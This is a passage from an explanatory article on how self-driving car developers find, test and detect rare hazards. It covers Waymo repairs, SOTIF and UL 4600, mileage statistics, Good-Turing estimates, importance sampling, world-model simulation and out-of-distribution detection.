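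Waymo's filings are too short to show where each failure began. For the Bay Area incursions, an outside investigator would need to know whether the software had labelled the lane as closed before the car crossed the cones. The NTSB had this kind of record for the Uber crash. Collecting more pictures of cones would be the wrong priority if the software had already labelled the lane as closed, while a better ranking of hazards could not have helped if it had missed the closure.

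### Why a repair can miss the next variant

Engineers usually begin a repair with the incidents they know about, and those may cover only a few of the ways in which a car can make the same mistake. Suppose there are 20 equally common kinds of closure that confuse the software, and the engineers fix only the kinds that appear in their incident reports. Thirteen independent incidents would on average cover:

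20 × [1 − (19/20)^13] ≈ 9.7 kinds

But Waymo's 13 incursions happened on three dates, and cars from the same fleet may have driven into the same closure one after another. If there were really only three independent scenes, they would cover at most three of the 20 kinds. (The 20 is invented, and a good repair also works on some scenes unlike those in the reports.)

A fix may also apply only under conditions that exclude a closely related problem. The June software improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. News accounts of the Interstate 280 incident mention a traffic break but no construction zone. If there was none, the improvement would not have applied, even though a human driver would see police blocking the road as much the same situation with or without construction.

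Repairs change the software, and a change can expose a fault elsewhere. The school bus problem began with an update to the prediction method. Before that, the priority-vehicle features had run without this problem. Waymo therefore has to test each repair on scenes the cars used to handle correctly, as well as on the incident that prompted it.

If incidents were infrequent before a repair, a company that resumes service after a month without one has only weak evidence that the repair worked. The spring incursions fell on three dates within 38 days, or about one every two weeks. At that rate, a fleet would have a 14% chance of going four weeks without an incident even if the repair did nothing, since e^(−2) ≈ 0.14.

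Quick repairs are still worthwhile. Waymo could correct the school bus software on more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks, and leaving a known fault in place while looking for every variant would have put more children at risk. But it is better to combine a quick repair with a restriction broad enough to cover the variants nobody has found. For example, a car that stays off the freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, whatever the cones look like. Such a restriction makes passengers' trips longer, and Waymo has a strong incentive to end it.

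Before Waymo's cars return to roads where people are working, the most informative test would involve closures that Waymo did not use to develop the fix, much as researchers withhold one type of spoof when they train a face-recognition system. Such a test could show whether the new software handles only the layouts from Phoenix, Burlingame and the other known incidents.

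## Finding unusual cases before release

To test a repair on road closures that no Waymo has driven into, engineers have to imagine such closures, find them in recordings or generate them. They have to find unusual cases in the same ways before a first release, when they have no incident reports to start from. They usually list hazards first, then use road driving to estimate how much the list has missed. Finally, they use simulation to look for failures that ordinary driving would take too long to reveal.

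### Listing hazards under ISO 21448

A camera system can work exactly as designed and still fail to recognise a pedestrian. ISO 26262, the older car-safety standard, does not cover this kind of failure because it addresses malfunctions of electrical and electronic parts. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, cite an assessment that found about 40% of the standard's software safety methods did not apply to machine learning.

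ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, is a separate standard that covers such failures. It deals with *functional insufficiencies*, where either the specification leaves something out or a component cannot do its job well enough. The 2022 text still applies, although the identical British edition, BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is under review.

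ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas, depending on whether the developers know about them and whether they make the car behave dangerously. Each area calls for different work:

| | Car behaves safely | Car behaves dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| **Known scenario** | Retest after updates | Repair the software or restrict where the car drives, then retest |
| **Unknown scenario** | Nothing to do until it turns up | Find as many as possible and estimate the risk from the rest |

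*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of an area reflects how many scenarios it contains, not how much risk they carry. A developer could fix a thousand minor problems and leave a fatal one. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) adds that the SOTIF standard provides no way to measure the set of hazardous scenarios and instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

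### A person pushing a bicycle across the road

According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), the analysis starts with the car's operational design domain (ODD). An ODD might include driving at 45 mph on a lit city road at night. Analysts then look for conditions that could cause trouble within the ODD, turn them into scenarios, and turn the scenarios into concrete tests.

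The analysts also need to know which behaviours would be dangerous. One approach, illustrated in *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), is to list the dangerous departures from each intended behaviour. For braking, the car might not brake when it should, brake too little, brake hard for no reason, or accelerate.

Next, they look for *triggering conditions*, features of a scenario that set off a dangerous response. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise-control system whose radar has a field of view too narrow for bends. This does no harm on a straight road, but on a bend the radar may not detect a slower car ahead in time. The bend and the slower car are the triggering condition, and the narrow field of view is the insufficiency.

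For the person with the bicycle, the analysts might write down this chain:

1. **Triggering condition:** someone walks beside a bicycle across the road, at night and far from a crosswalk.
2. **Performance insufficiency:** the classifier switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other".
3. **Specification insufficiency:** the software discards the object's earlier positions whenever the label changes, so it cannot work out that the object is crossing.
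4. **Dangerous behaviour:** the car does not brake.

This is roughly what happened with Uber's test car in Tempe. The chain of events is easier to write down after the crash, but an analyst could have found it beforehand, without thinking of bicycles, by asking what happens to the predicted path if the object's label changes.

Systems-theoretic process analysis is a formal way to ask such questions. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, then ask how each command could be missing, wrong or late. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) describes an application that produced 103 candidate scenarios, of which only 55 could involve triggering conditions. Most of the others concerned faults in control units or communication networks, which fall under ISO 26262.

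*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) begins by adding one triggering condition at a time to the operational design domain (ODD). This makes the cause of a failure easy to identify, but it can miss failures that need a combination of conditions, since darkness, the bicycle and the missing crosswalk may each be harmless alone. Testing combinations requires many more tests, because a list of 30 conditions gives 30 single tests, 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three.

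Multiplying the frequencies of two conditions can also give a misleading estimate of how often they occur together. Suppose 1 crossing in 100 is by a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and 1 in 5 happens at night. The product is 1 in 500. But if half of the crossings with bicycles happen at night, perhaps because people get off and push when their lights fail, the true figure is 1 in 200.

At first, the bicycle scenario is unknown and dangerous. It becomes known when an analyst writes it down or a test car fails on it, and it counts as safe once a repair passes its tests. A safe scenario can also become dangerous again. Waymo's 2025 software update made its cars pass school buses they had previously waited for, turning a scenario the company had reason to think was safe into an unknown hazard. The ISO standard therefore includes a clause on monitoring cars after release and resolving problems that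 emerge.

No list of unusual cases will be complete. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) object that industry standards focus on hazards already identified, although driverless cars have to operate in an open world. ISO 21448 does at least acknowledge the problem. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that developers cannot anticipate every rare case, but the standard still calls for them to determine how much those cases add to the remaining risk.

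### What UL 4600 adds

UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories, requires the developer to explain why all this work makes the car safe enough. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety since the 1990s, told a congressional subcommittee that he is the standard's primary author (Koopman, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*).

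The explanation takes the form of a *safety case*, which Koopman (2023), in *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes as a "transparent argument based on evidence". The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supplies evidence for each. For the bicycle, the main claim might be that the car will brake in time for a person crossing anywhere in the ODD. It would depend on at least these smaller claims:

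- The sensors detect the person early enough at night.
- The software keeps tracking the person when the label changes.
- The software predicts that people may cross away from crosswalks.
- The car brakes for anything whose path will cross its own.

Writing the argument down reveals gaps in it. Uber's engineers would have had trouble finding evidence for the third claim, because their software did not assign jaywalking pedestrians a goal of crossing the road. An assessor could also object that a few runs with one dummy on a dry track do not support a claim about every road in the ODD.

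A safety case also makes it harder to hide a particular weakness behind a good average. In a set of slides, Koopman (2024) defines acceptable safety as meeting every safety constraint, so fewer crashes overall would not excuse a car that drives past stopped school buses. The developer has to revise the safety case as field data come in. This applies even if nobody has been hurt, for example when the logs begin to contain many late reactions to people pushing bicycles.

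The weakness of this approach is that the developer writes the safety case. A company can choose claims it knows it can support, and a well-organised document may persuade readers more than its evidence justifies. UL 4600 calls for an independent assessment to counter this, but an assessor can still overlook a hazard that the developer never mentioned.

### How far would a car have to drive?

The most direct evidence of a self-driving car's safety would be a very long drive without a death. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how long that drive would have to be. Their benchmark was the US rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

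Let R be the chance of driving one mile without a fatality and C the confidence required. If the car drives n miles without a fatality, then:

C = 1 − R^n

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At the human rate, R = 0.9999999891. For 95% confidence:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles

This calculation is the exact form of the rule of three. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one death occurred during the test, that distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

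Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the cars would have to be involved in 96 deaths. At the human fatality rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Testing the injury rate takes much less driving because injuries are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars do no worse.

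A contributor to a 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, questioned the assumption of only a hundred cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driving for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The objection has become stronger as fleets have grown. Waymo's cars drive 50 million miles a quarter, so they cover 275 million miles in less than a year and a half.

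But Waymo's cars already carry passengers, whereas Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could prove before it released a car to the public. It is also unclear whether all the miles count towards the same system. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defended the calculation in the same discussion and said its main assumption is that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. If Waymo released new software every two months, each version would cover about 33 million miles, an eighth of the distance needed. Some of the older miles are surely still relevant, since most of the software stays the same, but after the school bus update nobody can assume that all of them are.

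Mileage also doesn't measure how varied the driving was. A car could drive 275 million miles around the same few suburbs without encountering a closed freeway lane.

### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

Developers can use a test log to estimate how much it has left out. They sort the recorded scenes into kinds and count the kinds that appear exactly once. In Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, the formula reads:

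chance that the next scene is of an unseen kind ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of kinds seen only once and n is the total number of scenes. This is the *Good–Turing estimate*, named after I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing. If a log contains 20,000 scenes and 60 kinds appear only once, the estimate is 60/20,000, or 0.3%. At that rate, a fleet that meets a million scenes a day would meet about 3,000 scenes a day whose kinds are not in the log.

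A log can provide evidence about scenes outside it. Of the 20,000 scenes in this log, 60 are the only ones of their kind. If any one of these had arrived last, its kind would have been new to the log. The formula assumes that the next scene is about as likely to be of a new kind as a randomly chosen scene from the log would have been if it had arrived last.

Like the rule of three, the formula works only if the scenes are independent and drawn from the distribution the car will meet in use. If a camera films the same wardrobe on a trolley in ten consecutive frames and the developer counts them as ten scenes, the wardrobe is no longer a kind seen once, and the estimate falls without any new evidence. Developers also cannot use a log from Phoenix to make the estimate for a city with snow.

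The result depends just as much on how finely the developer divides the scenes. If "person crossing the road" is a single kind, someone pushing a bicycle across in the dark doesn't count as new. Pal and colleagues show that merging kinds can only make the log appear more complete. They demonstrated this on 1,533 recordings from motion sensors worn on the body. The recordings fell into 14 kinds when sorted by activity alone, and into 78 when also sorted by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. This reduced the average number of examples per kind from about 110 to about 20.

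They also report that, with a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in kinds with fewer than five examples. This figure describes how thinly the sample is spread. It is not a Good–Turing estimate of the probability of unseen kinds, because they calculated it from each kind's share of the sample, which gives unseen kinds a probability of zero.

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) assume that an unknown kind of scene exists with a certain frequency, then calculate how many scenes a log needs before it very probably contains that kind and all the known ones. Finer categories describe traffic better but need more data. With 100 equally common kinds, a log needs about 760 scenes to have a 95% chance of containing them all, and with 1,000 kinds it needs about 9,900. Real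 kinds are not equally common, and including the rarest ones requires many more scenes.

### Knowing when to stop testing

A developer who checks the Good–Turing estimate every evening and stops testing the first time it looks low enough will tend to stop when the estimate is too low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides a limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it. Its method counts new kinds of failure instead of new kinds of scene, which is more relevant because a car may handle many unfamiliar scenes perfectly well.

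The method resembles a gambling game. Suppose the developer wants to show that less than 10% of future sessions would reveal a new kind of failure. In a simplified version, an imaginary gambler starts with $1. Each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.05, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.55. If the true chance of a new failure is 10% or more, the odds do not favour the gambler, who then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. So if the money does reach $20, the developer can stop. A run of 62 sessions without a new kind of failure would be enough:

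1.05^62 ≈ 20.6

The full method averages over many bets and starting times, because new failures are common at first and a gambler who started too early would go broke.

Li and colleagues tried it on recorded sessions of AI coding assistants, with 538 kinds of failure. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind was below 10%. A car would need a limit thousands of times lower. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million scenes, even in a perfect run.

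The method also treats a scraped bumper and a death as equally important. Its inventors accept this limitation and argue that no sampling method can avoid it, because an event too rare to detect may do unlimited harm.

### When every surprise is a new one

Koopman's *heavy-tail* objection is that repairing every failure found in testing may hardly improve the car. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, compared two imaginary cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. Each drives a billion test miles and so meets about 1,000 surprises.

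| | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds met in testing | Practically all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles per surprise after every repair | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

After the developer of the second car successfully fixes 1,000 kinds of surprise, 99,000 remain. Each occurs on average once every 100 billion miles, so the car still encounters one about every 1.01 million miles, compared with every 1 million miles before the repairs.

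The two cars have identical safety records before the repairs, but their Good–Turing estimates differ. For the first car, hardly any kind of surprise would appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new kind would be close to zero. For the second, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only ones of their kind, so the estimated chance would be 99%. A developer whose incident reports rarely describe the same kind of problem twice should therefore expect little improvement from fixing the problems one at a time.

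Koopman's example assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise. If each also fixed nine similar ones, the second car would go 1.11 million miles between surprises, which is still only a small improvement. If each fixed 50 similar ones, the car would go roughly double its original distance. In the abstract of his position paper, reproduced in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman accepts that generalising from observed events to whole classes of unusual situations will help. He put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide because nobody had measured how heavy the tail is.

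By 2026 Koopman was more certain, arguing in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that companies have found there are too many edge cases to catch them all. Many consist of ordinary things in a new combination. For example, if a person is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, wait for the person and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around. A model does not learn this difference from training images of people, poles and stop signs.

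He even suggests that any mistake by a self-driving car, short of an equipment defect, is by definition an edge case on which the car had too little training. That definition is too broad, because more training images would not have added crossing the street to the goals Uber's software could assign to a jaywalking pedestrian. Some surprises that seem to be separate rare cases may share a design fault, such as discarding an object's tracking history, so one repair could remove many of them.

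### From a recorded scene to thousands of variations

If ordinary driving produces dangerous scenes too slowly, developers can collect interesting ones in *scenario databases*, which store short pieces of traffic that a simulator can replay and change. *scenario.center* (2024) describes a public database built from real recordings and uses it to assess an example cruise-control system.

A database can also show how often each kind of scene occurs naturally. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) labels activities such as braking and changing lanes, searches for a combination of labels and counts how often it occurs per hour of driving.

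Developers can find gaps by comparing the database with a list of possible combinations. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) gives an example with three yes-or-no features, which allow 2³ = 8 classes. A recording that contains only one class has a coverage of 12.5%. Full coverage would be reassuring only if the three features were the ones that mattered.

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) distinguishes coverage from completeness, which means that no details are missing from the data. For example, a database may include many crossings but lack the paths that some of the pedestrians took. If the recording car's sensors often lost track of people behind parked vans, a simulator that replayed the recordings would leave out the people who are hardest to detect.

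An engineer can turn one recorded crossing into many simulated ones. Ten walking speeds, ten starting moments, four levels of light and four outfits give 1,600 variations. Volvo did this on a small scale when it simulated 20 versions of the Tempe crash. The other simulated road users have to react to the changes. If they only repeat their recorded movements, the car behind will drive through the test car when the test car brakes earlier than it did in the recording.

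Testing every variation soon becomes impractical, and most tests reveal little because the car handles them easily. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) argue in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that developers therefore need both a simulator and a method for choosing which scenes to run.

*Adaptive stress testing* treats that choice as a search for the most likely way to fail. At every step of a simulation, a search program picks small disturbances, such as a pedestrian who hesitates or a sensor that misjudges a distance. Its score rises as the simulation gets closer to a crash and falls when the disturbances are unlikely. Over many runs, the program learns which sequences of disturbances score well.

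The penalty for unlikely disturbances is essential. A simulated pedestrian who sprints into the road at 40 mph will cause a crash every time, so engineers learn nothing from the test. A pedestrian who starts to cross, pauses as the car slows and then continues is much more useful because real people do that. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a Stanford project, with advisers from the insurer Allstate, that used adaptive stress testing to find likely failures in simulation.

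The search resembles the way Bkav refined its masks to fool Face ID, except that here the developer is looking for the weaknesses. The search finds failures but does not measure how often they would occur on the road.

### Counting failures after looking for them

If a developer deliberately fills a test with dangerous crossings, the car will crash far more often than it would on the road. *Importance sampling* corrects for this. Let P(x) be the natural probability of scene x and Q(x) its probability in the test. Every failure counts in proportion to P/Q:

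failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ fail(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of simulated scenes, and fail(xᵢ) is 1 if the car fails in scene xᵢ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 1 scene in 10,000 contains a person crossing midblock with a bicycle, and the car fails in 5% of those scenes and in no others. Its failure rate is 1 in 200,000 scenes. A random test of 10,000 scenes would contain about one such crossing and probably no failures.

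Now let the developer put the crossing into half of the 10,000 scenes. The car fails about 250 times. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is:

250 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.000005

This is the correct answer, 1 in 200,000, with a typical error of about 6%. Random testing would need around 50 million scenes to be as precise.

The example is unrealistically favourable, because the developer already knew which scenes were dangerous. In practice, a program has to find them during testing, by shifting the test towards scenes that came close to a crash in earlier rounds. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested a complete driving system this way in a simulated highway scenario. Their method was 2 to 20 times faster than random simulation. This speedup is much smaller than the factor of 5,000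 in the invented example, and it was measured on only one kind of road.

Importance sampling can also produce a precise but wrong estimate. The car might also fail every time it meets a wardrobe on a trolley, which happens in 1 scene in 100,000. If the developer's search made such scenes a hundred times rarer in the test than on the road, a test of 10,000 scenes would almost certainly contain none. The developer would still report 1 failure in 200,000 scenes with a small margin of error, although the true rate would be three times as high.

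Li and colleagues use the same weights when a tester oversamples some tasks, and they require an upper limit on P/Q. A developer can guarantee this limit by drawing a fixed share of the test scenes at their natural frequency. If that share is half, no scene has a weight above 2. This keeps any one rare scene from greatly distorting the estimate. However, 5,000 naturally drawn scenes would still have only a 5% chance of including the wardrobe.

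### Generated driving scenes

Engineers used to build simulated streets by hand or reconstruct them from recordings. Now they can generate them with a *world model*, a program that has learned from large amounts of video how scenes look and change. In March 2025, the British self-driving company Wayve presented GAIA-2, which generates matching video for several cameras on a car. In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It produces lidar data as well as camera images, and engineers can describe the scene they want in words. Waymo's examples included a tornado and an elephant.

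Such a model could supply scenes that test fleets are unlikely to record. It could also add rain, darkness or a person with a bicycle to a recorded street, which is probably more useful than the elephant scene.

The examples' realistic appearance is only weak evidence that they make good tests. People judge a picture by whether its objects and movements make sense. Driving software may react to the same details quite differently from people, as two of the cars in the IIHS experiment did to reflective strips. A world model trained on few night-time videos of such strips might make them too dull, and the simulated car would then stop for a pedestrian whom the real car would hit.

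A better check would be to recreate real encounters in the generator and compare how the driving software responds to each version. As a made-up example, suppose the software misses 10% of real pedestrians in heavy rain but only 2% of generated ones. Tests on the generated scenes would then understate the miss rate by a factor of five, even if the images looked realistic. Developers most want to generate rare scenes, but the generator's realism is hardest to confirm for these because there are few real recordings to compare with.

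*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* concludes that ISO 21448 implicitly requires generated scenarios for fully automated driving to cover the real world, and no demonstration video can show that they do. Koopman expects generated data to help developers train a car for unusual combinations, but doubts that it will be enough, because a generator depends on the statistics of its training data.

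### "Only tests things you have thought of"

Koopman objected more broadly in 2018 that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". A simulator contains only the objects, behaviours and sensor faults that came from its makers or their data. If nobody included floodwater, a billion simulated miles will not reveal that the car drives into it. He said the same of closed test tracks.

An engineer may supply a search program with pedestrians, bicycles, darkness and a sensor error, and the program may combine them in a way the engineer would never have tried. This helps find the many surprises that consist of familiar parts, but not those that involve something the engineer didn't supply.

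World models weaken the objection a little more, since their training videos contain things the engineers never listed and nobody has to program each object. But someone still has to request an unusual scene, such as a tornado, or let the model generate scenes at random, which will rarely produce unusual ones.

When a test car encounters something unexpected on the road, developers can also add it to the simulator and generate variations. This brings back the heavy-tail problem, though each addition may cover a wider range of related scenes than a single repair would.

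The objection is therefore convincing against treating a simulation without failures as proof that a car is ready, but much less so against using simulation to find faults. A developer can measure how much the objection matters in a particular case. Each time a car on the road meets an unexpected situation, the developer can check whether the simulator, as it was the day before, could have produced it. If the simulator could have produced 45 of the last 50, about one such situation in ten is beyond what it can produce, and running it for longer will not uncover those.

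## Recognising an unfamiliar input in use and responding safely

Some inputs will not appear in any hazard list, test drive or simulation. A system in use therefore needs a way to detect that an input is unlike its training data, and a safe way to respond. The usual detection method computes a score for each input and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold.

### Two scores from the same raw numbers

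A classifier already computes a raw score for each category, written f₁, f₂ and so on. The *maximum softmax score* is the highest of the percentages that softmax makes from them:

S(x) = highest e^(fᵢ) / Σ e^(fⱼ)

The system flags an input if S is low, on the theory that a classifier should be less confident about unfamiliar things. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed replacing it with the *energy score*, which in its simplest form is:

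E(x) = −ln Σ e^(fⱼ)

Training raises the raw score of the correct category on familiar images, which makes the sum large and the energy low. The system therefore flags inputs with high energy.

Take the earlier example of a train that a classifier labels a billboard with 95% confidence, and compare it with a clear picture of a real billboard:

| Input | Car | Pedestrian | Billboard | Maximum softmax | Energy |
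|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real billboard (familiar) | 6 | 5 | 9.2 | 95% | −9.25 |
| Train (unfamiliar) | 1 | 0 | 4.2 | 95% | −4.25 |

For the real billboard, the three exponentials are 403, 148 and 9,897, which add up to 10,449. The softmax score is 9,897/10,449, or 95%, and the energy is −ln 10,449 = −9.25. For the train, the sum calculated earlier was 70.4 and the softmax score was also 95%, but the energy is −ln 70.4 = −4.25. No softmax threshold can separate the two inputs, but an energy threshold of −7 flags only the train.

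These raw scores are invented, but Liu and colleagues give a real example in which the softmax scores are almost as close. They trained a classifier on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it another photograph of that kind and one of a house number. The softmax scores were 1.0 for the first and 0.99 for the house number, and the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

They also tested both scores on six collections of unfamiliar images, with the threshold set to let 95% of familiar images through. The energy score did clearly better, but it still let through 33% of the unfamiliar images on average, compared with 51% for softmax. The energy score uses the same raw numbers as softmax, so both methods miss a train that looks enough like a billboard to get a raw score of 9.2.

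### Measuring distance from the training data

Other methods use the classifier's *features*, the numbers it computes from an image just before the raw scores. Similar images usually have similar features, so an input whose features are far from those of every training image is probably unfamiliar.

*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes an early version that treats each category as a cloud of points and scores an input by its *Mahalanobis distance*, which takes the shape of the cloud into account. If the features vary independently, the formula for one category is:

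distance² = Σ [(feature − category average) / category spread]²

Suppose billboards average 10 on one feature with a spread of 1, and 4 on a second feature with a spread of 2. Inputs at (13, 4) and (10, 7) are both 3 units from the average. The Mahalanobis distance is 3/1 = 3 for (13, 4) but only 3/2 = 1.5 for (10, 7), because billboards vary more on the second feature. The system computes this distance for every category and flags the input if the smallest distance is too large.

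This works only if the features capture what is unusual about the input. A network trained to tell cars from billboards may not have learned a feature that distinguishes a person pushing a bicycle from a person riding one.

### Results on road-anomaly benchmarks

Driving software also has to locate the unfamiliar object in the image. Benchmarks such as Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore require a score for every pixel. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), an anomaly in one part of SegmentMeIfYouCan is anything outside the 19 categories of Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset that many of these detectors train on.

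Researchers usually report two measures:

- **FPR95** is the share of ordinary pixels a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels. Lower is better. (Liu and colleagues use the same name for the reverse, the share of unfamiliar images that pass when 95% of familiar ones do.)
- **Average precision (AP)** is based on precision, the share of flagged pixels that really are anomalous. Researchers lower the threshold step by step to catch more of the anomalies, and average the precision along the way. A perfect detector scores 100%.

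Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, compare their new detector with earlier ones. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95, in per cent:

| Benchmark | LARAD | PixOOD | UNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 96.6 / 2.5 | 68.9 / 54.3 | 96.3 / 2.0 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 90.6 / 0.07 | 88.9 / 0.3 | 93.2 / 0.2 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 77.8 / 11.6 | 93.6 / 0.5 | 74.8 / 2.7 |
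| Fishyscapes Static | 98.0 / 0.04 | – | 95.8 / 0.3 |
| RoadAnomaly | 94.1 / 4.0 | 96.4 / 4.3 | 88.5 / 7.4 |

Detectors have improved a great deal. On Lost and Found, *OoDDINO* (2025) lists an average precision of 40% for the maximum softmax score, 57% for Mahalanobis distance and 93% for its own method. But no detector in the table is best on every benchmark. PixOOD is by far the best on Lost and Found but ranks last by a wide margin on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies. A developer who chose a detector from one benchmark could therefore pick one that works poorly on the road.

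Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's weaker result on Lost and Found to its reliance on the layout of the scene, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles. They designed it to use layout because the same traffic cone that is harmless at the roadside is a hazard in the lane. To train the detector to recognise this difference, they made over 6,000 images by moving ordinary background objects onto the road. Adding these images to the training data raised LARAD's AP on RoadAnomaly from 92.1% to 94.1%.

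Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are themselves trained programs, so distribution shift makes their results worse too. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) reports that a leading detector performed much worse in bad weather. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) reports that detectors trained on German streets all produced many false alarms on recordings from India, with more at night.

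Lidar benchmarks show that the task is much harder in three dimensions. In *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a standard method that combines several networks has an AP of only 6.9% and an FPR95 of 37%. Newer methods may do better, but Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026), in *DriveOSS*, still call unseen objects a major challenge for 3D perception. But a car can avoid an object without detecting that it is unfamiliar, because lidar can measure that something solid is 40 metres ahead even if the software cannot identify it.

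### Why almost every alarm is false

Benchmark images contain anomalies because researchers chose or edited them to. On the road, unfamiliar inputs are rare, which changes what an alarm means. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of familiar inputs. Among a million inputs:

- 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 of them
- 999,900 are familiar, and the detector flags 49,995 of them

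The share of alarms that are real is:

95 / (95 + 49,995) ≈ 0.19%

With a 5% false-alarm rate, about 1 alarm in 527 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag only about 1 familiar input in 10,500, a rate more than 500 times lower. If the car checks ten images a second, a 5% rate produces a false alarm every two seconds, and a car that braked for each one would be undriveable.

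Requiring the detector to flag three images in a row would help a lot if its errors were independent. It would then catch 0.95³ = 86% of unfamiliar objects and raise a false alarm on 0.05³ = 0.0125% of familiar ones, and about 41% of alarms would be real. In practice, the errors are correlated, because an odd shadow that triggers the detector in one image will probably do so in the next. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot's inputs are also correlated over time. A car usually meets one kind of weather on a trip, so a detector might raise false alarms all day in the first snow of winter.

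### What no detector can learn

Better engineering can lower the false-alarm rate, but there are also mathematical limits. In ordinary machine learning, a developer can often guarantee that, with enough training data, a program will get close to the best performance possible for its type. A developer cannot guarantee this for a detector that trains only on familiar data and must handle any kind of unfamiliar input, as Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper.

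One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Imagine a detector that measures only an object's height. Familiar objects are spread evenly between 1 and 2 metres, and unfamiliar ones all fall between 1.5 and 2 metres. The detector has to either accept or reject objects in that upper range. Let α be the share of all objects that are unfamiliar:

error from accepting them = α

error from rejecting them = (1 − α) / 2

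Accepting is better than rejecting if α is below one third, and worse if it is above. But the training data contain only familiar objects, and no amount of such data can show the value of α, or even that the overlap exists.

Fang and colleagues also proved that the problem can remain even when the two groups do not overlap. If there are infinitely many possible inputs and the detector's complexity is limited, as it is for ordinary neural networks, the detector will always fail on some arrangement of unfamiliar inputs. Roughly, these inputs can lie in the gaps between training examples, where the training data give no evidence about which side of the border they are on.

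They identify several assumptions that make learning possible again:

- **A finite number of possible inputs.** If the groups do not overlap and the model is flexible enough, a detector can learn to separate them. Digital images technically meet the first condition, since each pixel has a limited number of values. But even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has about 10^7,398 possible versions, so this is little practical comfort.
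- **A compatible detector.** If developers work with a finite number of familiar datasets, learning is possible exactly when, for each dataset, some single detector is nearly the best both on the familiar data and on every kind of unfamiliar input that could accompany them.
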